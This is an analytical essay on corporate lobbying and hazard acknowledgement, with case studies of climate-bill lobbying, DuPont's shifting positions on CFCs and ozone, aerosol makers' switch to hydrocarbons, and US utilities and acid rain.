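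Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances between environmentalists and profit-seeking firms "coalitions of the green and the greedy". They did not expect climate policy to work so smoothly, because the costs of cutting emissions fall heavily on particular industries while the benefits are spread over everyone.

### Evidence from lobbying

The most detailed statistical evidence concerns the American Clean Energy and Security Act, a bill that would have created a national cap-and-trade scheme for greenhouse gases. The House of Representatives passed it in June 2009, but it stalled in the Senate.

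For example, two aluminium producers that could read the same climate science took opposite sides on the bill. Smelting uses so much electricity that energy makes up about a fifth of the cost of production. Alcoa, which had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power covering most of its smelting, was one of the bill's most vocal supporters. Noranda, which bought power for its single smelter from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal, lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico.

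Kennard tested whether this holds more widely, using data on 8,216 publicly traded US firms in 276 industries. Kennard counted a firm as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. To estimate how much the bill would cost a firm's competitors, Kennard calculated the share of them in areas that relied heavily on coal power and the share in areas with coal reserves. An increase of one standard deviation in either share raised the probability of supportive lobbying by around 70 per cent.

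That increase is from a low base, since few firms lobbied for the bill. Missing data also reduced the samples to 2,722 and 531 observations. The result is a correlation, but the coal intensity of a firm's own location had a small and statistically insignificant effect, which fits the theory well. Competitors' costs therefore seem to have mattered more than the firm's own.

Electric utilities had more at stake than most firms. Kim, Urpelainen and Yang (2015), in *Electric utilities and American climate policy*, matched lobbying disclosures from 2009 and 2010 with data on the fuels that 1,655 utilities used. Only 4.9 per cent of the utilities lobbied individually on the House bill, but those that generated more power from renewables or natural gas, and so expected to gain from climate policy, were much more likely to do so.

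Kim and colleagues' coefficients imply that a utility with a 4.9 per cent chance of lobbying would have had roughly a 10 per cent chance if its renewable generation had been one standard deviation higher on their logarithmic scale. The figure for gas is about the same. Coal generation made practically no difference once they controlled for other sources of power.

But coal users had not accepted the bill. Kim and colleagues found that coal users worked mainly through trade associations and committees to prevent legislation, while the expected winners lobbied individually for provisions that would benefit them. Counting only individual firms' lobbying would therefore make the industry look friendlier to climate policy than it was.

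More recent spending figures show a similar division. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2026) reports that US-listed firms spend an average of $267,000 a year lobbying against climate policy and $195,000 lobbying for it. The opponents have more carbon-intensive businesses, and the supporters produce more green innovation.

These studies show that a firm's position tends to follow what it stands to gain or lose, but they did not measure what managers thought about the climate. Belief could explain part of the pattern, because managers who worried about climate change early may have invested in clean energy, which later made regulation cheaper for their firms. The studies also mostly compare different firms, whereas the question here is what the same firm does when its remedy becomes cheaper.

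### Opposing, supporting or waiting

Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, argues that firms respond to how much regulatory pressure they perceive as well as to what they expect to gain or lose. A firm that expects to lose from a rule has good reason to oppose it outright while the rule looks unlikely. Once regulation seems probable, the firm may do better to hedge, for instance by accepting some form of rule and lobbying to make it less costly. A firm that expects to gain has more reason to campaign when a rule has a realistic chance of passing.

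Kennard's model similarly predicts that firms that would gain from regulation stop contributing as a policymaker's own interest in it falls to zero, while opponents keep paying to prevent any change. Kennard cites the George W. Bush administration, when firms opposed to the Kyoto climate treaty lobbied heavily and firms that might have gained from climate policy exerted no significant pressure for it. A firm may therefore have a cheap remedy and keep quiet about it for years, then start advocating regulation after an election.

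Other influences can outweigh the cost of the remedy. *Fighting the Future* (Finnegan and Meckling, 2026) found that the US firms most exposed to short-term investors oppose climate policy more than other firms do. These investors want profits now, but a clean technology may take years to pay for itself, so a remedy that is cheap in the long run can look expensive to the firm.

Utilities also pay attention to the state governments that regulate them. *The home state effect*, by Meckling and Trachtman, shows that state policies and politics both influenced utilities' positions on the Clean Power Plan, a federal programme to reduce power stations' carbon emissions. Firms that work together on many issues can also put pressure on one another. *Breaking Ranks*, a study of business coalitions, describes how this pressure can lead a firm into "strategic opposition" to an environmental policy. Such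 a firm might privately welcome a rule but say nothing until its allies begin to change sides.

Lobbying does not settle what the law says. The American acid rain programme of 1990 gave utilities tradable permits expected to be worth about $5 billion a year, and interest groups competed for them. But Joskow and Schmalensee, in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, found that the states that produced and burned high-sulphur coal failed to block the law. Those states also received fewer permits than plausible neutral formulas would have given them.

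### Why stated costs are unreliable

If a high cost makes a rule less likely, a firm that opposes the rule has an incentive to exaggerate the cost and play down the hazard. Outsiders who want to know whether a cheaper remedy changed a firm's position often have to rely on the firm for the remedy's price.

In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared forecast with actual costs for 28 environmental and workplace safety rules, most of them American. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. Regulators made these forecasts, so the results don't prove that industry exaggerates, though readers often take them that way. In the 1999 working paper, Harrington and colleagues explain that they left out industry's forecasts because firms may overstate costs strategically.

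Industry can still influence the official figures. Regulators get much of their data from the firms they regulate. Those firms will quickly complain about an estimate that is too low, but nobody has the same incentive to correct one that is too high. A 1980 study by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett examined forecasts by both industry and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA's forecasts of capital spending on pollution control ranged from 26 per cent below the actual figure to 156 per cent above it. Industry's overestimates were somewhat larger, but Harrington and colleagues doubted whether the study's broad spending data were reliable enough for the comparison.

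Forecasts of total cost were often too high because a rule achieved less than expected. After a 1976 rule on emissions from coke ovens, for example, the industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because many firms did not fully comply. Forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were not consistently too high. In the 1999 version, which covered 25 rules, the EPA's forecasts of unit cost were too high for three rules, too low for four and about right for four. The US workplace safety agency had a similarly mixed record.

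Some remedies turned out worse than expected. When the EPA banned the pesticide aldicarb, it correctly predicted which alternatives farmers would use but overestimated how well those alternatives would work. It later allowed aldicarb again in some places. Repairs under a vehicle inspection programme cost slightly more and reduced emissions much less than forecast.

Regulators consistently overestimated unit costs for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits for sulphur. These rules let firms choose how to comply, so firms can find methods that the forecasters did not consider. For sulphur permits, some early industry estimates were about ten times the later market price.

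Newer reviews are more cautious about claiming a general bias in cost estimates. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation* reports 34 comparisons from nine case studies, which show only a slight tendency to overestimate costs and a similar one to overestimate benefits. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2023), in *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. The most common causes of error were wrong assumptions about what would have happened without the rule and too little attention to new technology. In the 2021 working version, Fraas and colleagues report that for nearly 70 per cent of the rules, firms complied in ways substantially different from what the EPA had expected. They call the earlier evidence of overestimation "largely suggestive".

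NADA, which represents American vehicle dealers, has made the opposite complaint. It says the EPA underestimated the cost of emission controls on trucks built between 2004 and 2010 by a factor of two to five. The dealers have an interest in that conclusion because they sell the trucks.

Even unbiased cost forecasts will usually be too high if a few rules turn out to be extremely expensive. Suppose nine rules cost 5 each and one costs 55, and nobody can tell beforehand which one is expensive. The average cost is 10, so 10 is an unbiased forecast for each rule, but it will be too high for nine of the ten. Finding more overestimates than underestimates therefore isn't enough on its own to show that anyone exaggerated.

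Firms can also overestimate costs in good faith. An engineer estimating the cost of a rule that may never take effect will probably price existing equipment, because looking for something better would cost money. In one American case, officials set the limit for a toxic chemical in cattle after hearing that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Once the limit was in force, farmers found ways to avoid the problem and had to destroy only three cows.

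If an industry's protests delay a rule for several years, the industry may use that time to develop a cheaper remedy. Its original cost estimate will then look exaggerated, even if it was a fair guess at what immediate compliance would have cost.

Firms sometimes benefit from making compliance look cheap. Harrington and colleagues cite the economist Evan Kwerel's argument that the incentive depends on the type of rule. When a government plans to charge a fee for each unit of pollution, firms want clean-up to look cheap, so that a low fee seems sufficient. When it plans to issue tradable permits, they want clean-up to look expensive, so that it issues more of them. A firm that hopes to raise its rivals' costs also has a reason to make the rule look affordable.

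A firm that switches from opposing a rule to supporting it may therefore lower its public cost estimate at the same time. In that case the change of position produced the lower estimate, but an outsider would think that a cheaper remedy had changed the firm's position. Investment records, prices paid to suppliers and competitors' costs are better evidence of the remedy's cost than what the firm tells legislators.

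### Telling strategy from a change of belief

When a remedy gets cheaper, one would expect firms to acknowledge the risk more, whether their managers have changed their minds or only what they say publicly. Internal records should show which happened, because managers who changed their minds should also have changed their private assessments, probably before the firm changed its public statements. If the private assessments stayed the same while the public statements changed, the firm has changed only what it is willing to say.

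Firms' behavior after the incentive disappears also helps distinguish belief from self-interest. A firm that spoke up about a hazard only because the remedy looked cheap should go quiet again if the remedy proves more expensive than it hoped. A firm that wanted a rule in order to hurt its rivals should lose interest in the hazard if the rivals catch up. People who have really come to believe in a danger are less likely to forget it then, especially if beliefs are as persistent as Akerlof and Dickens assumed.

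If a firm's statements about a hazard are strategic, they should vary with the audience. The firm might stress the hazard to legislators considering a rule that would help the firm, and play it down to customers or in countries where a similar rule would hurt the firm. A firm whose managers are convinced the hazard is real should be more consistent, and should also take precautions that no regulator or customer will notice. Lawyers may still stop it from speaking freely in some settings, so a difference in wording is weaker evidence than a difference in conduct.

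Belief can affect B in the acknowledgement rule, because managers who think a hazard is real will expect more lawsuits and more anger if they hide it. In the earlier example, a rise in B from 3 to 7 would make the firm speak even at a cost of 20. An acknowledgement made while the remedy is still expensive and no regulation is in prospect is therefore better evidence of belief than one made after the price has fallen.

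DuPont's case shows how hard these tests can be to apply. Maxwell and Briscoe report that once the company committed to a phase-out, it stopped emphasising scientific uncertainty and began emphasising the risks of delay. In 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the timetable. By then DuPont needed a market for its substitutes, so the change fits a commercial strategy. But the evidence of ozone loss had become much stronger, which could have changed the executives' minds.

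## Ozone: DuPont, its rivals and the makers of spray cans

Between 1974 and 1992, the evidence against CFCs, the prospects for replacing them and the companies' positions all changed several times, though not always at the same time. The companies had access to the same research but faced very different costs. Replacing the CFCs in refrigerators required new and expensive chemicals, while makers of spray cans could switch to hydrocarbon gases that cost less than CFCs.

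### A promise to stop

In 1972, before anyone had claimed that its product did harm, DuPont invited other manufacturers to a meeting about fluorocarbons, the chemical family that includes CFCs. The company noted that almost a billion pounds of them escaped into the air each year and said it would be "prudent" to look for effects on plants and animals. Nineteen companies then set up a joint research programme, which eventually spent at least $20 million, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

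After Molina and Rowland published their theory, DuPont announced in a newspaper advertisement on 30 June 1975 that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard. The promise required nothing of DuPont at the time, and the company would decide which evidence was reputable. Meanwhile, DuPont told Congress that it was safe to wait two or three years for more research. A spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

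Greenpeace's *Du Pont* reports that two weeks after the advertisement, a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman, Irving Shapiro, as calling the theory "a science fiction tale". The paper is a campaign document and gives the remark at second hand, so it is weak evidence of what he thought. Shapiro was not hostile to environmental law in general. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, he had a senior colleague help draft the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. In 1980 DuPont broke with its trade association to support a law that made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites, though it still fought rules on its own products.

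DuPont also spent about $70 million looking for replacements in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. By the end of the decade its scientists had identified several candidates, but each was either too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, the company's chairman at the time of the 1988 phase-out, later wrote that the replacements "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

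CFCs were becoming less profitable. Spray cans had been their largest use, and American consumers began to abandon CFC sprays in 1975. That left US producers with more factories than they needed, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. By 1980 DuPont had less to lose from a ban than in 1974, but it still opposed one.

### When the danger seemed to shrink

In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFC emissions at mid-1970s rates would eventually destroy 16.5 per cent of the ozone layer. The EPA, which had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, proposed in 1980 to restrict other uses and eventually ban the chemicals altogether. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group of producers and users, to oppose the proposal.

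The estimate then dropped sharply. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981), a paper submitted to a United Nations committee, put the eventual ozone loss from the same emissions at 5 to 7 per cent. Chemists had remeasured several atmospheric reactions and found rates well outside the Academy's margin of error. The Academy's own later studies also suggested a smaller loss, perhaps half the 1979 figure, according to Resources' *The Chlorofluorocarbon Problem*, and by 1983 the Academy's range was 2 to 4 per cent.

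The manufacturers used the new figures to argue for delay. Ground measurements had shown no fall in ozone during the 1970s, and statisticians could by then detect a change of 1 or 2 per cent in a decade. The association called this an "early warning system". It argued that governments could put off regulation until the theory was secure or the instruments showed a real decline.

The most common CFCs last for 75 to 110 years in the atmosphere, as Rowland explained in EPA Journal's *Our Fragile Atmosphere* in 1986, so by the time instruments detected ozone loss, decades of further damage would be unavoidable. Several Antarctic research stations had already recorded ozone levels about 20 per cent below normal in 1981, but Andersen and colleagues report that none of them published the results or asked the other stations for confirmation.

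DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes during these years. Estimates of the hazard had fallen, new rules had become less likely, and customers would not pay more for a replacement. Belief in a smaller hazard may have contributed to the decision, but many independent scientists shared that belief at the time.

### The statement of September 1986

In May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. At one station the loss since the 1960s had reached 40 per cent. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine, the weather or the sun was the cause. CFC production had returned to its mid-1970s level, because growing sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had made up for the lost sales to makers of spray cans. DuPont expected production to keep growing by several per cent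 a year.

The internal assessment by Joe Steed and Mack McFarland in June 1986 started from that expected growth. They proposed holding production at existing levels, which was mild compared with the immediate 85 per cent cut that EPA officials were publicly saying was needed to stop chlorine from building up. Steed was considering politics as well as chemistry, since he and the director of the Alliance believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. So the best evidence of what DuPont privately believed comes partly from a man who also expected regulation.

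The public statement followed in September, signed by Joseph Glas, the head of the CFC division. DuPont said it had opposed rules until then because any damage would come slowly, which left time for research, and because total production had not been growing. Now production was growing again and the research might take decades, so the company concluded that it would be "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" in the meantime. DuPont was now arguing for limits on the basis of the same scientific uncertainty it had used in the 1970s to argue for waiting.

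DuPont conceded little about the hazard itself. It cited measurements showing no lasting change in global ozone, and said that models predicted significant depletion if emissions rose to between three and five times their current level. It described such a rise as the result of "high sustained" growth. But emissions that grow by 3 per cent a year triple in about 37 years and reach five times their starting level in about 54, so the case DuPont presented as extreme was close to its own forecast.

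The statement does not mention the ozone hole, but a company spokesman apparently did. Montague's *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*, a newsletter item from the time, reports that the spokesman attributed the new position to recent findings that CFCs destroy ozone and to the 40 per cent drop in ozone over the South Pole. If the report is accurate, the spokesman acknowledged more than Glas did in writing.

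DuPont's customers took a similar position. Richard Barnett, who chaired the Alliance and ran a division of a large air-conditioner manufacturer, wrote in EPA Journal that the science did not demonstrate "any actual risk from current CFC use". Yet the Alliance now supported a worldwide limit on the growth of production capacity. It had long tried to prevent rules that applied only in the United States and so helped foreign competitors. DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce its new policy before announcing its own.

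### Expensive substitutes and a market that needed a law

Cheaper substitutes did not cause any of this. A team of experts that the EPA assembled in 1987 estimated that substitutes would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. That implies a cost of roughly $4 to $9 a kilogram. Maxwell and Briscoe report an even higher price for substitutes, five to ten times that of CFCs.

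A high price for substitutes could still suit DuPont if the law restricted CFCs. If a substitute sold for five times the price of a CFC and customers bought only two-fifths as much, revenue would double. The company expected something like this. Its estimate that substitutes were about five years away made it easier for governments to restrict CFCs by law. The EPA and environmental groups soon began pressing for a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years.

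Other officials doubted that the substitutes would become available. In a March 1987 list of questions, now in the Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone V (1 of 12)*, the Commerce Department complained that the EPA's whole plan seemed to depend on 134a, a "mysterious substance" from an unknown supplier. DuPont later based its hopes for refrigeration on this compound.

### From the treaty to the phase-out

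On 16 September 1987, twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by the end of the century. On the same day, a research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and measured chlorine monoxide, a by-product of ozone destruction, at about 500 times its normal level. Ozone fell sharply at the same point in the flight (C&EN, 1988). Maxwell and Briscoe regard the expedition's results as definitive proof that chlorine was linked to the hole.

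DuPont did not change its position, though this was an obvious moment to keep its promise if it was waiting only for reputable evidence. In his letter to the senators the following March, Heckert repeated the 1975 pledge but added that there was "no available measure of the contribution of CFCs to any observed ozone change". One can defend this position, because conditions over Antarctica are unusual and nobody had yet shown that ozone was thinning where most people live.

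Eleven days later, the Ozone Trends Panel showed exactly that. The Los Angeles Times reported that ozone had fallen since 1969 by 2.3 per cent over the United States and 4 per cent over Australia and New Zealand. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry, so at least one DuPont scientist probably knew what the panel would report when Heckert wrote his letter. Maxwell and Briscoe do not say whether McFarland had told Heckert. Once the findings were public, McFarland and Steed recommended ending almost all CFC production, and senior management agreed.

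DuPont's commitment was conditional. A spokeswoman said the company expected to phase out most CFCs by the end of the century if it could find non-toxic substitutes and a commercial way to make them. According to Falkner, DuPont spent more than $30 million on alternatives in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, the largest effort of any producer.

Glas seems to have been sincerely pleased with the decision. *Making of the Ozone Hole* (Abbotts, 1990) recounts that he told the New York Times his children said it was fantastic when he broke the news to his family, and that "it felt good". The Greenpeace paper quotes him on the "tremendous market potential" that would open up once regulation had removed most of a $3 billion business, and he could have meant both statements.

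### The same science in Europe

DuPont's main European rivals were Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France. When Steed tried to win over other producers in 1986, the Europeans suspected that DuPont wanted a treaty to exploit a breakthrough it had made in substitutes. They eventually accepted a limit, but only one that allowed some growth. In February 1987 the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, complained that some European industry representatives seemed content to let the talks drag on. Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended. Andersen and colleagues, who took part in the treaty's work, describe ICI as obstructionist and slow to accept the science even after the signing.

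All these companies could read the same journals, so the evidence alone cannot explain the difference. The European producers had more to lose from limits because their customers still used CFCs in spray cans, a business DuPont had lost a decade earlier. DuPont also faced the possibility that the US government would regulate alone, while Britain and France were resisting strict controls. Both lower costs and expected regulation gave DuPont reason to move earlier, and comparing the companies cannot show how much each mattered.

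Hoechst, the largest German CFC producer, agreed to a phase-out after DuPont did but set an earlier deadline. It accepted an eventual phase-out in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission called for a 95 per cent cut. Four months later it set a target of 1995, while DuPont was still aiming for 2000. CFCs brought in about 0.5 per cent of Hoechst's sales, compared with 2 per cent of DuPont's, and Hoechst was already moving from bulk chemicals to more profitable specialised ones. It set the new target before Greenpeace's campaign against it peaked, though political and public pressure had been building for some time.

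ICI showed little surprise at DuPont's phase-out announcement. Mike Harris, an ICI manager, said it had been clear that "ultimately there won't be any fully halogenated CFCs around", meaning the most durable and damaging kind. By 1988, then, ICI also expected these CFCs to disappear. That expectation concerned the market and the law, and it does not show what ICI's managers thought about the hazard.

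### DuPont defends its own substitutes

Once the main CFCs were being phased out, producers had to defend their replacements, which fell into two main families. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still contain chlorine but mostly break down before they reach the ozone layer. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which include 134a, contain no chlorine but warm the climate. DuPont planned to meet as much as 40 per cent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs.

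Environmental groups wanted to ban many of the HCFCs too. In January 1990 a DuPont spokesman told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could replace them soon. The company argued that even the possibility of a ban would discourage investment, and that without HCFCs many users would keep their CFC equipment for longer and release more chlorine overall. The argument was serious, since one of the compounds, HCFC-123, had less than 2 per cent of the ozone-depleting power of the CFC used in most refrigerators. But DuPont also had HCFCs to sell, so it stood to gain if legislators accepted the argument.

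Congress limited HCFCs anyway, and by 1991 DuPont accepted regulation of the most damaging ones. The industry did better in the treaty negotiations. In London in 1990, governments agreed only to a voluntary end date of 2040, or 2020 if possible. In Copenhagen two years later, they set a phase-out date of 2020, but the American delegation, with French support, won an exception until 2030 for air conditioners for large buildings. Falkner attributes much of this outcome to lobbying from the United States, where DuPont was a leading HCFC producer.

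ICI, by contrast, had added no new HCFC capacity and tried to persuade its customers and the British government that they could move quickly to HFCs. European governments other than France then campaigned for earlier limits on HCFCs, while the United States resisted. This nearly reversed their positions of the mid-1980s, when the Americans had wanted a stricter treaty and the Europeans had held back. DuPont and ICI had nearly changed places too, which is the clearest sign in the ozone dispute that lobbying positions followed what each company had to sell.

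DuPont was slowing down the end of HCFCs, but it was not simply becoming more cautious about regulation. In October 1991, after a United Nations report found that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, it brought forward its own deadline for ending CFC production to 1996, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. It could defend HCFCs without denying that they harm ozone, by saying that the alternatives were worse or not ready.

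DuPont's position on HCFCs changed later, when it was selling many of the alternatives. McFarland (2007), in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*, told Congress that the company supported a faster phase-out because alternatives were by then available for virtually every use.

### Did DuPont follow the science?

McFarland told the same congressional committee that DuPont had acted on the panel's findings and its own evaluation of them, more than two years before governments agreed to a phase-out. This was the company's usual explanation for its 1988 decision. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) offers a broader version of this explanation, arguing that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials influenced both the American government and DuPont, whose decisions then changed the choices facing everyone else.

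Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont's economic interests mattered more, though they conclude that the treaty also needed the science and the political alarm over the ozone hole. Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN's environment programme, had a simpler commercial explanation: patents no longer protected CFCs. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had not influenced them. The producers spent a decade fighting the ozone theory, which makes it hard to believe some sceptics' claim that they invented it to sell replacements.

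The table sets DuPont's behaviour beside the things that might have caused it.

| Period | Evidence of harm | Prospect of new rules | Prospects for substitutes | What DuPont did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–80 | Strong: 16.5 per cent eventual loss | Rising | No market | Opposed new rules |
| 1981–83 | Weaker: 2 to 4 per cent by 1983 | Falling | No market | Ended substitutes research |
| 1985–86 | Ozone hole, cause disputed | Rising | Profitable if rules came | Backed a limit on emissions |
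| Autumn 1987 | Chlorine linked to the hole | Treaty signed | Treaty would create a market | Kept its position |
| March 1988 | Loss found over populated regions | Rising again | Still about five years away | Announced a phase-out |

In the early 1980s and again in 1986, science, politics and commerce all pushed DuPont in the same direction. The scientific explanation fits worst with the autumn of 1987, when the evidence became much stronger and the company did nothing. The economic explanation fits poorly with March 1988, because nothing about the substitutes improved that month. If the panel only sped up a change already under way, as Maxwell and Briscoe argue, the reason for the hurry could still be either the findings or the expected regulation.

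Falkner objects to the science explanation on other grounds. The panel's report left some questions open and did not recommend an end to CFC production. DuPont could have called the Montreal treaty a sensible compromise, as most of its customers did. Falkner thinks DuPont saw where the debate was heading and moved first so that it could help design an orderly phase-out.

Falkner focuses on why that decision had such large effects. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they relied on companies to tell them what was possible, which gave the companies what he calls "technological power". When DuPont endorsed a phase-out, the head of the EPA took it as an "unmistakable signal" that alternatives could soon be available. A year later a UN panel that included industry experts concluded that the world could cut the main CFCs by more than 95 per cent by 2000.

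This account explains DuPont's influence better than its motives. It also complicates the idea that a cheaper remedy changes a firm's position, because DuPont's own research decisions partly determined the remedy's price and availability. DuPont stopped working on substitutes in the early 1980s, which made them look further away. In 1986 it resumed the work and told governments that substitutes were within reach.

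DuPont's managers may have expected in 1986 to profit from a phase-out, but those profits were not guaranteed either. Electronics firms bought the most profitable of the remaining CFCs, a solvent they had long called essential. They then switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, so DuPont never got the chance to sell them a replacement. World consumption of the solvent fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Congress also taxed the extra profits that producers earned as CFCs became scarce.

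DuPont most likely changed its lobbying position in 1986 because it expected both regulation and profits. The panel's findings, directly or through the politics that followed, probably changed what the company said about the hazard in 1988. A fall in the cost of making substitutes explains neither change.

### Spray cans, where the remedy was cheap

In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced at a news conference that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. It changed to hydrocarbon propellants and advertised the environmental advantage. Gillette and others followed. Spray cans accounted for more than half of American CFC consumption in 1974 and less than 5 per cent by 1978. Most companies had switched before the federal ban took effect.

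EPA Journal reports that the new sprays cost less to manufacture than the old ones. Andersen and colleagues write that the saving was large enough for Mexico's spray-can industry to lead its own conversion. If a cheap remedy makes a firm more willing to acknowledge a hazard, we would expect to see that effect among spray-can makers.

The companies talked about ozone mostly to sell their products. Johnson Wax advertised that its sprays were safe for the ozone layer, and most American cans came to carry labels listing them as free of fluorocarbons. The labels described only the ingredients, and Johnson Wax could run its advertisements without taking a view on whether Molina and Rowland were right, because customers who were already worried would buy the sprays whatever the company believed. Maxwell and Briscoe, and Andersen and colleagues, both describe the company's actions and advertising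 but do not quote its opinion of the theory.

The advertisements were also not strictly acknowledgements, because Johnson Wax no longer sold the hazardous product and was warning customers about its competitors' cans. Admitting that its own earlier sprays might have caused harm would have been a less attractive message.

Other firms in the industry could buy the same cheap propellants, but many attacked the scientists instead. Andersen and colleagues cite a newspaper report that the trade magazine Aerosol Age suggested Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents, and they also describe efforts to blacklist researchers who spoke in favour of regulation. Most companies probably changed their behaviour because they were losing customers. People were boycotting CFC sprays, Oregon had banned them, and Johnson Wax was advertising against them.

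This cheap remedy badly hurt DuPont, because spray-can makers that switched to hydrocarbons no longer needed to buy fluorocarbons. Customers left so quickly that DuPont had no time to bring out a less damaging propellant, and a spokesman complained that the government's timetable "leaves us without a short-term replacement". The remedy saved spray-can makers money, but the sales DuPont lost gave it a reason to keep disputing the danger.

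Europe is an even harder case for the idea that cheaper safeguards make an industry more candid. Until the late 1980s, European spray-can makers questioned the science and said that no alternatives were available. Yet the products they sold in the United States had been free of CFCs since the American ban, so they knew that alternatives worked. In 1987, cosmetic and convenience sprays still made up more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone.

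Hydrocarbon propellant was cheaper, but a factory had to pay for conversion before it could save money. The European companies still converted quickly once the Montreal treaty was in place. At first they hoped to use an HCFC, which would have meant fewer changes to their factories. Then Johnson Wax and Talbec began to sell hydrocarbon sprays as "ozone friendly", and the rest of the industry followed. Within about two years most European countries were on course for a 90 per cent cut, which the availability of a cheap and proven alternative had not produced in the previous ten years.

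The American makers of foam food containers gave up CFCs in 1988. Their substitute cost slightly more, but not enough for shoppers to notice. McDonald's and other chains had warned that they would stop buying packaging made with CFCs, and Joseph Bow, the president of the makers' trade association, openly gave this as the reason for the switch: "the industry obviously doesn't want to lose these accounts".

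## Acid rain: American utilities and Britain's power board

American power companies, like European spray-can makers, had a cheap remedy available for years before they had to act, but few people in the industry realised how cheaply they could reduce acid rain.

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides react in the air to make sulphuric and nitric acid. In the United States most of the sulphur dioxide came from coal-fired power stations. All rain is slightly acidic, with a natural pH of about 5.0 over temperate forests (a lower pH means more acid). *Acid Rain*, a 1990 survey of the evidence by Kulp, the former research director of the federal acid rain programme, gives an average of 4.2 for western Pennsylvania, about six times as acidic. Rain that acidic can kill the fish in lakes with thin soil and little limestone around them.

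Wind carries the pollution for hundreds of miles, so power stations in the Midwest affected lakes in New York, New England and Canada. Earlier clean-air rules had made this worse. To meet limits on local pollution in the 1970s, utilities built more than 400 tall chimneys, which sent the sulphur further away (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*).

### Scrubbers, western coal and permits

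A scrubber washes sulphur dioxide out of a power station's exhaust gas, usually with limestone. It can remove 90 per cent of the sulphur, but it is expensive, especially when a utility adds it to an old power station. Kulp put the price of a large scrubber at about $100 million.

A utility could instead burn low-sulphur coal. The cheapest came from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana, far from the power stations that needed it. Until 1976 a federal commission set railway freight rates. Two laws, in 1976 and 1980, let the railways set their own prices and sign contracts with customers, and the average cost of carrying this coal to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Utilities also found inexpensive ways to adapt their boilers to burn it. Sulphur emissions from the power stations that Congress later regulated were falling from 1985, ten years before the new limits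 took effect.

Low-sulphur western coal threatened the high-sulphur mines of Appalachia and the Midwest, much as hydrocarbon propellants had threatened DuPont. Congress protected those mines in 1977, before acid rain was a political issue, by requiring new coal-fired power stations to remove 70 to 90 per cent of the sulphur in whatever coal they burned. In practice every new station needed a scrubber, even if it burned low-sulphur coal, which therefore lost much of its advantage. Joskow and Schmalensee describe the rule as a victory for high-sulphur coal producers, who did better when the remedy was expensive.

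In 1990 Congress instead left the choice of remedy to the utilities. It set a national limit on sulphur emissions from power stations, about half the 1980 level, and divided the total into permits to emit one ton each. The 263 dirtiest generating units had to comply from 1995 and nearly all the others from 2000. A utility that emitted less than its permits allowed could sell or save the spare ones.

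An example with invented numbers shows why this can cost less. Suppose two power stations each have to cut 1,000 tons, and removing a ton costs $100 at the first and $500 at the second. If each makes its own cuts, together they spend $600,000. With permits, the first can cut 2,000 tons for $200,000 and sell 1,000 spare permits to the second for $250 each. The second then spends $250,000 instead of $500,000. The first makes $50,000, so it is better off than without the law.

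### What the industry claimed

On 3 February 1982 the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of America's investor-owned utilities, ran an advertisement in the Washington Post suggesting that the causes of acid rain were still unclear and that Congress needed more facts to legislate sensibly. According to bleu255's web page *1982 Edison Electric Institute advertisement Washington Post*, readers could order a free booklet by Alan Katzenstein, who wrote a similar one about second-hand smoke for the Tobacco Institute in 1987. Because the tobacco booklet came later, we cannot infer from it why the utilities chose him.

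The industry's scientists were more forthcoming. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities had founded in 1972, had the world's largest privately funded acid rain programme by 1983. That November its magazine devoted an issue to the subject. EPRI Journal's *Acid Rain Research* (1983) accepted that human emissions of sulphur and nitrogen far outweighed natural ones in the north-eastern quarter of the United States. It added that, over large regions and long periods, "some link clearly exists between what goes up and what comes down". It also reported a National Academy of Sciences finding that halving emissions in the eastern states could roughly halve the sulphur that fell there.

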